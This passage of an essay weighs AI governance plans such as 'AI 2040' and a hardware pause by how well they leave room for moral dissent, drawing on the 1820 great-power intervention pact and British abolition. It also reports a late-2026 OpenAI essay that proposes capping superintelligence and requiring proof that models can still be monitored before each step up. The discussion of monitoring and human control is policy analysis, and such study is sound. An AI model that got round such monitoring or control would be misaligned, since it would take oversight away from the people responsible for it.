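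*AI 2040* has clear advantages over Plan C for moral contest, because public research and dozens of developers would make it harder for one group to fix its values in everyone's AI. But either government could halt the work in any licensed data center, so a movement that both disliked would have no large computer to rely on. Rival governments can still cooperate against dissenters, as Russia, Austria and Prussia did in 1820 when they jointly declared that they might intervene against revolutions in other states. Buterin's own proposal for a hardware pause avoids part of this problem, because the bodies in charge could only stop all industrial AI or none of it.

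The extra time would also be short by the standards of moral change. The deal in 2029 would come eleven years before superintelligence in 2040. British abolitionists needed twenty years to end their country's slave trade and forty-six to pass a law against slavery, and they started with a claim that many people were already willing to hear.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI moved closer to the idea of a shared limit. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* describes an essay in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people must stay in control of the future. They want the industry to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit only as people get better at understanding and controlling it. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards work, starting with proof that people can still monitor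 the model. Altman and Brockman hope that several companies will succeed instead of one, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it.

Human control can exist without open moral contest. In Jamaica in 1800, it would have meant control by the planters. The limits would also hold back OpenAI's competitors, and the company says its own pause in September made it lose ground to them. HK01 notes that OpenAI has not explained who would set the standards or how anyone would make every laboratory follow them.
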